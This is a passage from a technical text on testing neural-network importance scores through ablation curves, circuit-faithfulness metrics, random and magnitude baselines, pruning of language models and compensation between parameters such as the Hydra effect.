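The trapezoidal rule divides the area into strips, one between each pair of neighbouring points. The area of a strip is its width times the average performance at its two edges. The width is the difference between the two shares on a linear axis, or between their logarithms on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase therefore has the same width.

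| Strip | Linear width | Logarithmic width | Average height under P | Average height under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.009 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.09 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10% to 100% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

On the linear axis, P's area is 0.009 × 0.30 + 0.09 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.876 and Q's is 0.900, so Q scores higher. On the logarithmic axis, dividing by the total width of 3 keeps the area between 0 and 1. P's area is then (0.30 + 0.70 + 0.90)/3 = 0.63 and Q's is 0.50, so P scores higher.

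Q has the larger area on the linear axis because the last strip makes up nine tenths of the width, and Q is slightly better there. The linear axis suits an engineer who expects to keep a large part of the network. The logarithmic axis suits a claim about a small set of weights, but it has no natural starting point, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding a measurement at 0.01 per cent, with zero performance under both rankings, would lower P's area from 0.63 to 0.48 and Q's from 0.50 to 0.38. Logarithmic areas are therefore comparable only when the curves use the same points.

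### Faithfulness and the benchmark score

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed version of this test for language models, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four models and tasks such as indirect object identification, arithmetic and school science questions. It ranks attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them, not individual weights. Everything outside the chosen circuit takes the value it would have on a matched input, usually one with a different answer. The benchmark fixes these matched inputs in advance because, as Miller and colleagues had argued, the choice of input largely determines which task the circuit has to perform.

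The benchmark measures performance, m, as a difference between logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the matched input. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the full network, −2 for the fully ablated one and 2.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4.5/6 = 0.75. The circuit has recovered three quarters of what the ablation took away.

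Dividing by the gap between the full and ablated networks makes curves from different tasks easier to compare. But when that gap is small, tiny changes in the circuit produce large changes in the ratio, so the full network has to be able to do the task. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small answered only 6 per cent of their multiple-choice questions correctly, so its faithfulness curve on that task would mean little.

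The integrated circuit performance ratio, or CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk,

where Cₖ is the circuit that contains a share k of the connections. In practice, the benchmark measures f at ten sizes (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent) and applies the trapezoidal rule on a linear axis. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, which makes circuits built from whole components large by this measure.

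The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), a companion score, is the area between the faithfulness curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. CPR rises as the circuit favours the right answer more strongly, even beyond the full model's level, whereas any departure from the full model worsens CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find components that help a model perform well, and CMD to explain everything the model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour.

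CMD can give a worse score to a ranking that correctly identifies influential components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that ranking by absolute score puts components that strongly oppose the right answer near the top. Small circuits then contain these components, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD.

The benchmark also shows that a good match with single effects doesn't guarantee a good curve. Mueller and colleagues ranked connections by their exact effects, measured one at a time, and by a gradient-based estimate that follows a path between two inputs. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the exact effects gave a CMD of 0.02 and the estimate 0.03. In Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters, the exact effects gave 0.49 and the estimate 0.02. They offer two possible reasons: they had to use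 fewer examples for the exact measurements, and effects measured separately may not predict the effect of removing many connections at once.

Even among circuits of the same size, the more faithful one can perform worse. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits produced by the same method. It measured faithfulness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the full model's outputs, using resampled replacements, and then measured performance on held-out data. For four selection methods, the more faithful circuit performed worse on held-out data in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs in one group of tests. In one comparison that used zeros as replacements, the more faithful circuit's held-out performance was an average of 11.75 percentage points lower in the pairs that faithfulness ranked in the wrong order. A small difference between two faithfulness curves is therefore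 weak evidence that one ranking is better.

### Two flaws in CPR and a proposed alternative

In *Matryoshka Attribution* (2026), Arora, Acharya and colleagues describe two flaws in CPR. The first is that faithfulness has no upper limit. Some components lower the right answer's score, so a circuit without them can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the ablated one −2 and a circuit 10, the circuit's faithfulness is 12/6 = 2. Values above 1 at some sizes can then offset failures at others. A faithfulness curve that is 0.5 over half the axis and 1.5 over the other half has a CPR of 1, the same as one that matches the full model at every size. The first curve has a CMD of 0.5, while the second has a CMD of 0.

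The other flaw is that large circuits dominate the area. The ten sizes are spaced roughly logarithmically, but the widths of the strips are measured on a linear scale. Circuits with more than 20 per cent of the connections account for 80 per cent of the axis, while circuits with up to 1 per cent account for less than 1 per cent of it. A ranking could therefore put the thousand most important connections in the best possible order and barely improve its score.

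Even a random order has a CPR of about 0.25. Its circuits with up to half of the connections typically have a faithfulness of 0, but the last circuit is the whole network, so its faithfulness is 1 by definition. The final strip under the curve therefore contributes (1 − 0.5) × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25. Some published methods do no better. In Arora and colleagues' validation results for whole components, the first-order gradient score had a CPR of 0.25 on four of the twelve combinations of model and task. Without the random order for comparison, a reader might mistake 0.25 for partial success.

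Arora and colleagues propose another measure, compactness, which replaces both the unbounded ratio and the linear axis. For each circuit size kᵢ, let Aᵢ be the share of examples on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the answer to the matched input. Then

Compactness = Σ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) · (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁)/2, divided by (log kₙ − log k₁),

where k₁ is the smallest size and kₙ the largest. Each Aᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so an excessive preference for the right answer at one size can't make up for wrong answers at another. Suppose a random order's circuits get everything wrong up to half of the network, and the full network gets everything right. On the benchmark's ten sizes, the random order then has a compactness of ½ × log 2/log 1000, or about 0.05.

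Arora and colleagues acknowledge that compactness doesn't count changes that leave the preferred answer the same, whereas the logit difference can register partial effects. Compactness also doesn't test whether a circuit reproduces the model's confidence or its mistakes. The two measures can therefore rank methods in opposite orders. Arora and colleagues applied both measures to neurons in a Llama model on four grammar tasks and four arithmetic tasks, treating the same neuron at different word positions as separate items. The table gives averages over their eight published results.

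| Ranking | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| A mask trained for a single sparsity | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, sizes drawn evenly | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, sizes drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale | 3.90 | 0.62 |

The trained mask has more than three times the CPR of integrated gradients but less than half the compactness. Integrated gradients is the better choice here for finding a small set of neurons that is enough to produce the right answers, even though the trained mask does better on the benchmark's main score.

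### Learning the order directly

Most importance scores estimate the effect of changing one item and then assume that the resulting order will also work for sets. Matryoshka Attribution instead trains the order itself to do well across sets of many sizes. The model's own parameters stay frozen, and only the scores change, starting from zero. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random size k between 1 and the number of components minus 1, along with a pair of matched inputs.
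2. Give each component a mask value between 0 and 1 that rises with its score. Adjust all the values together until they add up to k.
3. Run the model on the first input. Each component passes on a mixture of its own output and its output on the matched input, with the mask value setting the proportions.
4. Compute a loss that is lower when the model still favours the first input's answer, and use its gradient to adjust the scores.

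In step 2, the mask value is σ(s + c), where s is the component's score, c is a number shared by all components, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2 and k is 1, c is about −1.11 and the mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. If k is 2, c is about 1.11 and the values are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger k raises every mask value without changing their order, so the circuits for different sizes are nested, like the matryoshka dolls that give the method its name. In the final test, each mask value is either 1 or 0, so the top k components keep their own outputs and the rest take the replacements.

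This training optimises something very close to the area under the restoration curve. Drawing k evenly gives every circuit size equal weight, as CPR does, while drawing it on a logarithmic scale gives small circuits more weight, as compactness does. The last two rows of the table above show the trade-off.

Arora and colleagues entered the method's ranking of connections on the benchmark's public leaderboard, where it took first place with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard uses a secret test set, so memorising particular examples can't explain the result. Ranking whole components with the method also took less computation than measuring the effect of each one, requiring 500 backward passes per task instead of 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes.

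However, the circuits that score 5.6 don't reproduce the model, because a circuit that matched it at every size would score 1. If faithfulness averages 5.6 across the axis, then CMD, its average distance from 1, is at least 4.6. A random order stays much closer to the model's behaviour, with a CMD of about 0.75. In these experiments, Arora and colleagues trained the scores to maximise the logit difference, so the result is strong evidence that the method finds connections that support the right answer and leaves out those that oppose it. It isn't evidence that the network needs the top-ranked connections, because the benchmark doesn't remove them from an otherwise intact network.

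Arora and colleagues also ranked parts of the weight changes made by fine-tuning, and they report that a small part of those changes accounted for a behaviour the fine-tuning had trained.

### Keeping only the top-ranked weights

In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights, starting with the lowest-scoring. To score a weight, they multiply its movement caused by the training examples at each training step by the average gradient of the network's output along that step, then add up the products over all steps. These contributions, the untrained network's output and a separate term for weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training) add up to the final output. The calculation resembles integrated gradients, but it follows the path the network took during training instead of a straight line from zero.

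Eichin and colleagues tested the ranking on a small image network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They kept the highest-ranked weights, set the rest to zero and left the output layer intact so that the network could still make predictions. They removed between 70 and 99 per cent of the weights and repeated the experiment five times. They compared the results with those of an existing method that removes weights by magnitude in stages and retrains the network after each stage.

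The two methods reached comparable accuracy. This is a good result for the new score, because only the magnitude method involved retraining, which usually repairs some of the damage from pruning. The networks pruned with the new score also produced outputs closer to the original network's at every sparsity, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This second advantage is harder to interpret, because retraining alters the remaining weights and so can move the outputs away from the original ones even if the method removed exactly the right weights. To isolate the quality of the rankings, an experimenter would use each ranking to remove the same number of weights from the same trained network, without retraining.

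The score does as well as one pruning method on one small network, which shows that it carries useful information about which weights can be removed. This result doesn't show that the order is close to the best possible, or that a first-order score would do worse. It also doesn't show that the network needs the top-ranked weights, since the experiment never removes them from an otherwise intact network. Eichin and colleagues say that the comparison isn't meant to present a leading pruning method and that their framework isn't designed to give causal explanations.

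The ablation also doesn't match the score. The score measures what a weight's movement during training contributed, but the ablation sets the weight to zero instead of returning it to its initial value. Removing a weight that started large and hardly moved can therefore do damage even if its score is low. Repeating the ablation with weights reset to their initial values would check the score more directly.

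### When performance reaches the floor

An ablation curve can distinguish between rankings only while the model performs better than chance. A classifier with ten equally common classes gets about 10 per cent right by guessing. Once removals have reduced its accuracy to that level, the curve stays flat, apart from noise, whether the next weights removed are important or useless.

In a network with a super weight, a highest-first curve can hit this floor at the first step. Two rankings that both put the super weight first but disagree about everything else would then have nearly identical curves and areas, so the curves couldn't be used to compare the rest of the rankings. One remedy is to leave the super weight in place and remove the other parameters in ranked order, much as Yu and colleagues did in Llama-7B. Removing fewer parameters at each step near the top of the ranking also helps when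 the collapse is gradual enough to have intermediate points.

Plotting loss instead of accuracy removes the flat line, but differences between the curves of badly damaged networks still reveal little about what the intact network relied on. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. A badly damaged network can have a loss of 5 or 10 because it is confident in wrong answers, and further removals may raise or lower that confidence.

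A restoration curve starts at the floor and stays there until enough parameters have been restored to work together. In the six-weight network, restoring A alone looks as useless as restoring E alone, although A is half of a working pair. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. In their comparison, ranking components by the effect of restoring each one alone into an ablated network did about as well as random order. Matryoshka Attribution's average lead in CPR was 1.78 over this ranking and 1.79 over the random one. Its lead was 0.92 over a ranking by the effect of replacing each component alone in the intact network, where the other components were still working.

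Lowest-first curves have a corresponding ceiling, because if the network has many spare weights, the experimenter can remove the first 20 per cent in almost any reasonable order without harm. Equal performance there doesn't show that two rankings are equally good. The experimenter should therefore measure the intact and fully ablated networks first, find the range of sparsities where performance lies clearly between the two, and compare rankings within that range. Setting the range with a few trial removals on separate data prevents the experimenter from choosing one where a favoured ranking happens to look best.

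## Random and magnitude baselines

A steep drop or a long plateau in an ablation curve is weak evidence for a ranking by itself, because removing other parameters might have had the same effect. Some networks can lose a random fifth of their weights with little harm, while others collapse under almost any large removal. The experimenter therefore repeats the measurement with controls, which keep some properties of the score's selection and randomise the rest. If a control does as well as the score, the properties they share are enough to explain the result.

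### Five controls

Every control removes the same number of parameters from the same network as the score does. The table lists the controls from usually easiest to usually hardest to beat.

| Control | What it keeps | What the score has ruled out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random over the whole network | The total number removed | Any removal of this size has the same effect |
| Random with the same number per layer | The number removed from each layer | The score only picks the right layers |
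| Scores shuffled within each layer | Every layer's full set of scores | The same, for a whole curve or correlation |
| Random, matched on layer and magnitude | The number removed from each layer and the sizes of those weights | The score only picks weights of the right size |
| The magnitude ranking | Nothing, as it is a rival ranking | A ranking that needs no data does as well |

At a single sparsity, shuffling the scores within each layer is the same as removing the same number of weights from each layer at random. Shuffling is more useful for testing a whole ranking, because one shuffle gives a complete random order with the right number of weights per layer at every sparsity. It can also be used to check correlations. If the scores correlate at 0.9 with the measured effects both before and after shuffling, the correlation comes from how the scores rank the layers.

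Matching on magnitude matters because many scores contain |w| as a factor. The experimenter sorts each layer's weights by size into, say, 20 bins, counts how many of the weights selected by the score fall in each bin, and draws the same number from that bin at random. The control fails when the selection includes nearly every weight in a bin, because a random draw then picks mostly the same weights. This often happens with a layer's few largest weights.

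An importance score can do better than random draws matched for weight size and still do worse than ranking weights by magnitude alone. Suppose a score marks some large weights for deletion. Deleting random weights of the same size may do more damage, so the score beats the random baseline, but deleting the smallest weights might have done almost no damage.

### A score that only picks layers

A network has 100 weights in layer A and 900 in layer B. Removing any weight in A raises the loss by 0.01. In B, half of the weights have no effect and removing any of the others raises the loss by 0.002, so the average is 0.001. The effects are additive. A score ranks every weight in A above every weight in B but orders the weights within each layer at random. The experimenter removes 200 weights.

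| How the 200 weights are chosen | From A | From B | Expected rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random over the whole network | 20 | 180 | 0.38 |
| Lowest by the score | 0 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Random with the same number per layer | 0 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Lowest by measured effect | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Removing the weights that the score ranks lowest does about half as much damage as random removal over the whole network, but no less than random removal from the same layers. With a correct ranking, the removal would have done no damage. Someone who wants to compress the network can still use the result by deleting weights from B at random, but the score gives no reason to think that one weight in B matters more than another.

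### Turning random draws into a test

Suppose the score's selection is no better than a random draw that satisfies the same constraints. If the experimenter makes 99 such draws and measures the damage from each, the score's result is then one of 100 interchangeable results, and the chance that it is the best of them is 1 in 100. More generally,

p = (b + 1)/(N + 1),

where N is the number of draws and b is the number that did at least as well as the score, counting ties. With 99 draws the smallest attainable p-value is 0.01. If three of the 99 draws match or beat the score, p is 0.04. Reaching 0.001 takes 999 draws.

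With a single random draw, p can't go below 0.5, because a worthless score beats one draw half the time. One draw is also a poor guide to the usual effect of random removal. A random 10 per cent of a language model's weights includes a given super weight only one time in ten, so most single draws would miss the worst damage. Results also vary for image networks, even after further training. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, removed a random 20 per cent of the filters from each layer of VGG-19, an image network, and fine-tuned what was left. In one series of 20 such runs, accuracy ranged from 71.1 to 73.0 per cent. Chance in the fine-tuning contributed to that spread, but for a paper with only one of those runs as its baseline, the choice of run could have changed its method's apparent advantage by almost two points.

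The experimenter has to fix the sparsity before looking at the results, since testing ten sparsities gives a useless score ten chances to pass. Alternatively, the experimenter can shuffle the scores within layers 99 times, compute the area under each ablation curve, and run one test on the areas. A score can get a small p-value by beating all 99 shuffles by a trivial margin, so the report should give the median and range of the shuffled results next to the score's own result.

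Without retraining, 99 draws at one second each take less than two minutes. When every pruned network has to be retrained, most studies can manage only three to five runs per method. Retraining also makes the score's result vary from run to run, so the comparison is between two groups of runs. With three runs each, there are 20 ways to assign the six results to the two groups, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.05, even if all three of the score's runs beat all three controls. With five runs each, the minimum is 1 in 252, or 0.004.

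### Studies in which the controls did as well

In 2020 two teams independently tested methods that choose which weights to remove before the network is trained. SNIP uses the unsigned first-order score |g·w|, while GraSP is designed to preserve gradient flow through the network. A third approach, the lottery ticket, trains the network, keeps the largest weights, and resets them to their initial values. All three methods then train the smaller network.

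In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) assigned random labels and scrambled the pixels in the data used to choose which weights to keep, then trained the pruned networks on the correct data. The networks performed as well as they did without the corruption. Su and colleagues also rearranged each layer's mask at random, keeping the same number of weights in each layer, and accuracy again didn't fall.

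They then stopped using scores. Their "random tickets" keep a fixed share of each layer's parameters, chosen at random, and the share shrinks with depth. In a ResNet, a type of image network, layer l of L keeps a share proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), except for the final layer, which keeps 30 per cent. With three layers under this rule, the shares would be in the ratio 12 : 6 : 2. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet32 over three trials on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The full network reached 94.6 per cent.

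| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | 92.6 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| SNIP | 92.8 | 91.2 | 87.9 |
| GraSP | 92.8 | 91.8 | 89.2 |
| Random ticket | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 |

With 98 per cent of the weights removed, the random ticket reached 43.9 per cent accuracy on a harder set of photographs, compared with 39.4 for GraSP and 32.1 for SNIP. In another network, VGG19, GraSP did slightly better than the random ticket at the same sparsity (57.1 against 55.9). The random tickets succeeded because of their layer proportions. Su and colleagues found that the downward trend in these proportions and its steepness both mattered, which partly explains why random removal over the whole network is so easy to beat.

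*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested SNIP, GraSP, the data-free method SynFlow, and magnitude on four image networks, with three to five seeds each. The methods generally beat random removal over the whole network. In VGG-16, for instance, SNIP could remove 59 per cent of the weights without reducing the final accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for random removal. But shuffling the masks within layers preserved or improved accuracy for all four methods, so their advantage came from how many weights they removed from each layer.

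Before training, a weight's magnitude is a random number whose typical scale depends on its layer, so ranking weights by magnitude mostly ranks the layers. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same scale, removing weights by magnitude did no better than removing them at random.

At very high sparsities, shuffling SynFlow's masks within layers improved accuracy in two of the networks. In VGG-16, SynFlow had removed every weight from 52 per cent of the neurons, and shuffling spread the removals out so that no neuron lost all its weights. Shuffling within layers therefore erases any pattern across neurons as well as the choice of individual weights. A researcher can shuffle within each neuron's weights instead to separate the two effects.

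Frankle and colleagues also inverted each ranking and removed the highest-ranked weights. Accuracy fell for magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow, but not for GraSP, which undermines GraSP's rationale. Passing this test does not show that a score ranks weights correctly within a layer. Inverting a ranking of the whole network also reverses which layers lose the most weights, so a score that contains information only about layers can pass.

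*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) examines the weights for an explanation and reports that shuffling barely changed the distribution of the surviving weights in each layer. This is expected before training, when a layer's weights are still drawn at random from the same distribution.

Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling the mask did lower accuracy when they pruned by magnitude after training, and that the other methods also became more sensitive to shuffling as training progressed. One method passed Su and colleagues' checks. It trains the network fully, removes the smallest weights and retrains the rest from their trained values. At 90 per cent sparsity in ResNet32, shuffling the surviving values within each layer reduced accuracy from 94.1 to 92.4 per cent. That shuffle left the mask in place, so it shows that the trained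 values matter but doesn't directly test whether it matters which positions survived.

*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that, even early in training, masks found by its search method consistently outperform their shuffled and inverted controls in ResNet-20, especially at high sparsity.

Papers use the phrase "random pruning" for different controls. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, chose the number of channels (filters) to keep in each layer at random but used a score to decide which ones. They drew 100 configurations and fine-tuned the most promising one. In ResNet-50, with about 70 per cent of the computation left, six scores gave error rates between 24.33 and 24.77 per cent, compared with 23.85 per cent for the full network. The lowest error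 came from one of the simplest scores, the square root of the sum of a filter's squared weights.

For one of the six, Li and colleagues measured the effect of silencing each channel in turn by recording how far the network's outputs moved. This oracle ranking finished at 24.66 per cent, no better than ranking filters by size. The comparison included no networks with channels chosen at random within each layer, so the near tie doesn't show that the choice of channels is irrelevant. Fine-tuning for 25 epochs may also have hidden differences that existed immediately after removal.

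Magnitude is also hard to beat when pruning continues throughout training. In *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them*, Nowak, Grooten and colleagues (2023) studied networks that repeatedly drop their lowest-ranked weights and grow new connections, using about 7,000 training runs on several kinds of network. Most scores for ranking weights performed similarly, but in the sparsest networks plain magnitude gave most of the best results, ahead of scores that also used gradients.

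### Why agreement between scores is not evidence

Huang and colleagues' results show why several scores can rank parameters in nearly the same order without that order being right. They compared four scores for filters: the sum of the absolute weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, the distance from the layer's most central point, and the total distance from the other filters. Within most layers, the rankings correlated above 0.9.

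The four scores agree for geometric reasons. Huang and colleagues found that the filters' weights in a well-trained layer roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero. The filters' central point is therefore close to zero, so a filter's distance from it is close to the filter's own size. With hundreds or thousands of weights in a filter, the two measures of size are also nearly proportional. All four scores therefore essentially measure filter size, and they would agree even if size had nothing to do with importance.

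The two measures of filter size may not be proportional across layers. For a filter with d weights and a standard deviation of σ, the sum of absolute values is about 0.8·σ·d, and the square root of the sum of squares is about σ·√d. A filter with 100 weights and σ = 0.1 scores about 8 on the first measure and 1 on the second. One with 400 weights and σ = 0.04 scores about 12.8 and 0.8, so the two measures give opposite rankings. In VGG16, Huang and colleagues found that rankings of filters across the whole network agreed much less than rankings within layers. Rankings based on activations or gradients often differed from those based on size, even within a layer.

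Scores can also agree because they share a factor, as |w| and |g·w| do. The logarithm of |g·w| is log|g| + log|w|. If these two terms are independent and have equal variance, log|g·w| correlates with log|w| at 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the true effects of removal are. Scores can also miss the same effect. In the one-weight network at its minimum, the first-order score and its square are both zero because the gradient is zero, even though removing the weight changes the loss.

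Agreement between two importance rankings would support a ranking if the errors in their scores were unrelated. But checking this requires measuring the effects of removing parameters, and we could use those measurements to test the ranking directly. Disagreement is more informative, because two different orders can't both be correct for the same ablation.

### Language models pruned without retraining

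Large language models are the clearest case of other scores beating magnitude by a wide margin. Retraining them is expensive, so engineers often skip it after deleting weights. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed half of the weights from every layer of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters. Removing the smallest weights raised its perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000, while their own method, SparseGPT, lowered it to 8.21. Average accuracy on five tasks was 70.3 per cent for the intact model, 31.1 after magnitude pruning and 70.5 after SparseGPT.

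SparseGPT prunes one layer at a time and aims to preserve that layer's output. Its score for a weight is w² divided by the matching diagonal entry of H⁻¹, where H is a matrix that records how strongly the layer's inputs vary together. This score equals the squared error left in the output after removing the weight and adjusting the others that feed the same neuron to compensate. SparseGPT also makes this adjustment, so its lead over magnitude pruning comes from both the ranking and the adjustment.

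Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which makes no repair. The score of the weight from input j to output i is

Sᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖,

where ‖xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of input j over a small sample of text. Removing that weight alone changes the output by wᵢⱼ times the input at every word position, and squaring and adding these changes gives Sᵢⱼ². So Wanda's score is exactly the effect of a single removal, up to a square root, if one measures the effect on the layer's output instead of on the model's loss.

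The second factor matters because inputs in a large language model differ widely in scale. Once models reach about 6 billion parameters, a few features take values about 100 times larger than usual, and setting them to zero badly damages the model's predictions. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 100 through a weight of 0.1 and an input of 1 through a weight of 1. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, which changes the output by 10, while Wanda removes the larger weight, which changes it by only 1.

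Removing half of the weights from LLaMA-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.68 to 17.29 with magnitude pruning, 7.22 with SparseGPT and 7.26 with Wanda. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0 per cent to 46.9 with magnitude pruning, 54.9 with SparseGPT and 54.2 with Wanda. The gap was smaller in LLaMA-65B, where magnitude pruning raised perplexity from 3.56 to 5.90 and the other two methods each raised it to 4.57. Every method removed the same share of each layer, so the differences between them were not due to how the removals were divided among layers.

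Magnitude ranked all the weights in a layer together, while Wanda ranked the weights feeding each output separately. Sun and colleagues therefore tested each score with each grouping in LLaMA-7B, without SparseGPT's repair. The table gives the perplexities.

| Score | Whole layer | Weights with the same output | Weights with the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| SparseGPT's score | 7.91 | 7.41 | 8.86 |
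| Wanda | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

Among weights with the same input, ‖xⱼ‖ is constant, so all three scores rank weights by magnitude and select the same ones. This grouping alone lowers magnitude's perplexity from 17.29 to 8.86, which closes most of the gap to Wanda. A likely reason is that every input, including the few enormous ones, keeps the larger half of its weights. This supports the explanation based on outlier activations, and it also means that the published comparison of 17.29 with 7.26 overstates the score's own contribution. Wanda's perplexity is still clearly lower than magnitude's when both scores are compared over whole layers (7.95 against 17.29) or within outputs (7.26 against 13.41).

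Part of SparseGPT's advantage over magnitude pruning comes from adjusting the surviving weights. When Sun and colleagues made this adjustment after magnitude pruning, perplexity fell to 12.56. The same adjustment left Wanda's perplexity almost unchanged at 7.32. At 70 per cent sparsity, Wanda's perplexity rose to 84.5 without the adjustment and 29.7 with it, so its success at 50 per cent doesn't extend to weights much higher in its ranking.

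Magnitude is therefore too weak a baseline for a new score in a large language model. Wanda is a better one, and computing its scores for LLaMA-7B takes about half a second once the inputs have been recorded, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT's. It also remains a standard point of reference. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on compressing a Polish language model, presents Wanda as much better than magnitude and competitive with SparseGPT. A fair comparison between a new score and Wanda uses the same layer-by-layer sparsity, grouping and calibration text for both scores, and repairs either both networks or neither.

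## When parameters compensate for one another

Even an exact measurement of the effect of removing one parameter can be a poor guide to the effect of removing two. Suppose a network outputs max(a, b), the larger of two parameters, with a = b = 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, so each removal has an effect of 0. Setting both to zero reduces the output to 0. A score that predicted both single effects perfectly would place a and b at the bottom of the ranking, so anyone who pruned from the bottom would remove both.

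The effects of removing parameters one at a time can also add up to more than the effect of removing them together. If the network outputs the smaller number, min(a, b), removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0, and removing the other as well has no further effect. The single effects add up to 2, but the joint effect is only 1.

### The interaction between two weights

Write Δ(i) for the effect of removing weight i alone and Δ(i, j) for the effect of removing i and j together. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

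I(i, j) = Δ(i, j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j).

The interaction, which is the joint effect minus the two single effects, is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the maximum and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the minimum. The sum of the single effects understates the joint damage when the interaction is positive and overstates it when the interaction is negative.

For a loss, the Taylor expansion shows where the interaction comes from. Up to second order, each single effect is the sum of the weight's two Taylor terms, −g·w + ½·H·w². Removing both weights gives the same four terms plus one more, which comes from the two equal off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, Hᵢⱼ and Hⱼᵢ. Each appears with a factor of ½, so together they contribute Hᵢⱼ·wᵢ·wⱼ. Subtracting the single effects leaves

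I(i, j) ≈ Hᵢⱼ·wᵢ·wⱼ.

In the earlier example with the loss ½·(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and both weights at 1, the off-diagonal entry is 1, so the formula gives an interaction of 1. The measured effects give the same value, 2 − ½ − ½ = 1.

The formula is exact there because the loss is quadratic, but it fails for the maximum of a and b. With a = 1 and b = 0.9, the output equals a for any small change in either number, so every second derivative is zero and the formula predicts no interaction. But removing a lowers the output by 0.1, removing b doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 1, so the true interaction is 0.9. The gradient for b and the effect of removing b alone are also both zero, just as they would be for a parameter that does nothing.

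Optimal Brain Damage ignores these off-diagonal entries. Gemma 2 2B has about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ pairs of weights, so nobody could store an entry for every pair. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoids storing them by computing one sum for each weight, which is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·wᵢ·wⱼ when every weight goes to zero. This includes the interactions in the score, but it combines a weight's interactions with all the others, including those that nobody plans to remove. A large positive interaction can also cancel a large negative one in the sum.

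### Redundancy and response

In the network that outputs max(a, b), removing a doesn't change b. The redundancy is already in the trained values. In a network with several layers, compensation can also arise because a later component takes an earlier one's output as input, so removing the earlier component changes the later one's output.

An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by removing the earlier component while holding all the later ones at their normal outputs. If damage now appears, the later components had been masking it by changing their outputs. If there is still no damage, as with max(a, b) when b stays at 1, the backup was already in place before the removal.

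A later component can hide the effect of removing an earlier one in two ways. Suppose the earlier component normally adds 5 to the output. The later component could act as a backup, adding nothing while the 5 is present and adding 5 when it is missing, so the output is 5 either way. It could also act as an eraser, subtracting whatever the earlier component adds, so the output is 0 either way. Removing the earlier component doesn't change the output in either case, but only the backup preserves a contribution that the network was using.

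### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave the first systematic account of how later components change after an earlier one is removed. They tested a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer language model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the word the intact model had ranked first.

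McGrath and colleagues compared this total effect with the layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit when every other layer keeps its normal output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers, so one would expect the total effect to be at least as large. On one prompt, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this compensation after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off.

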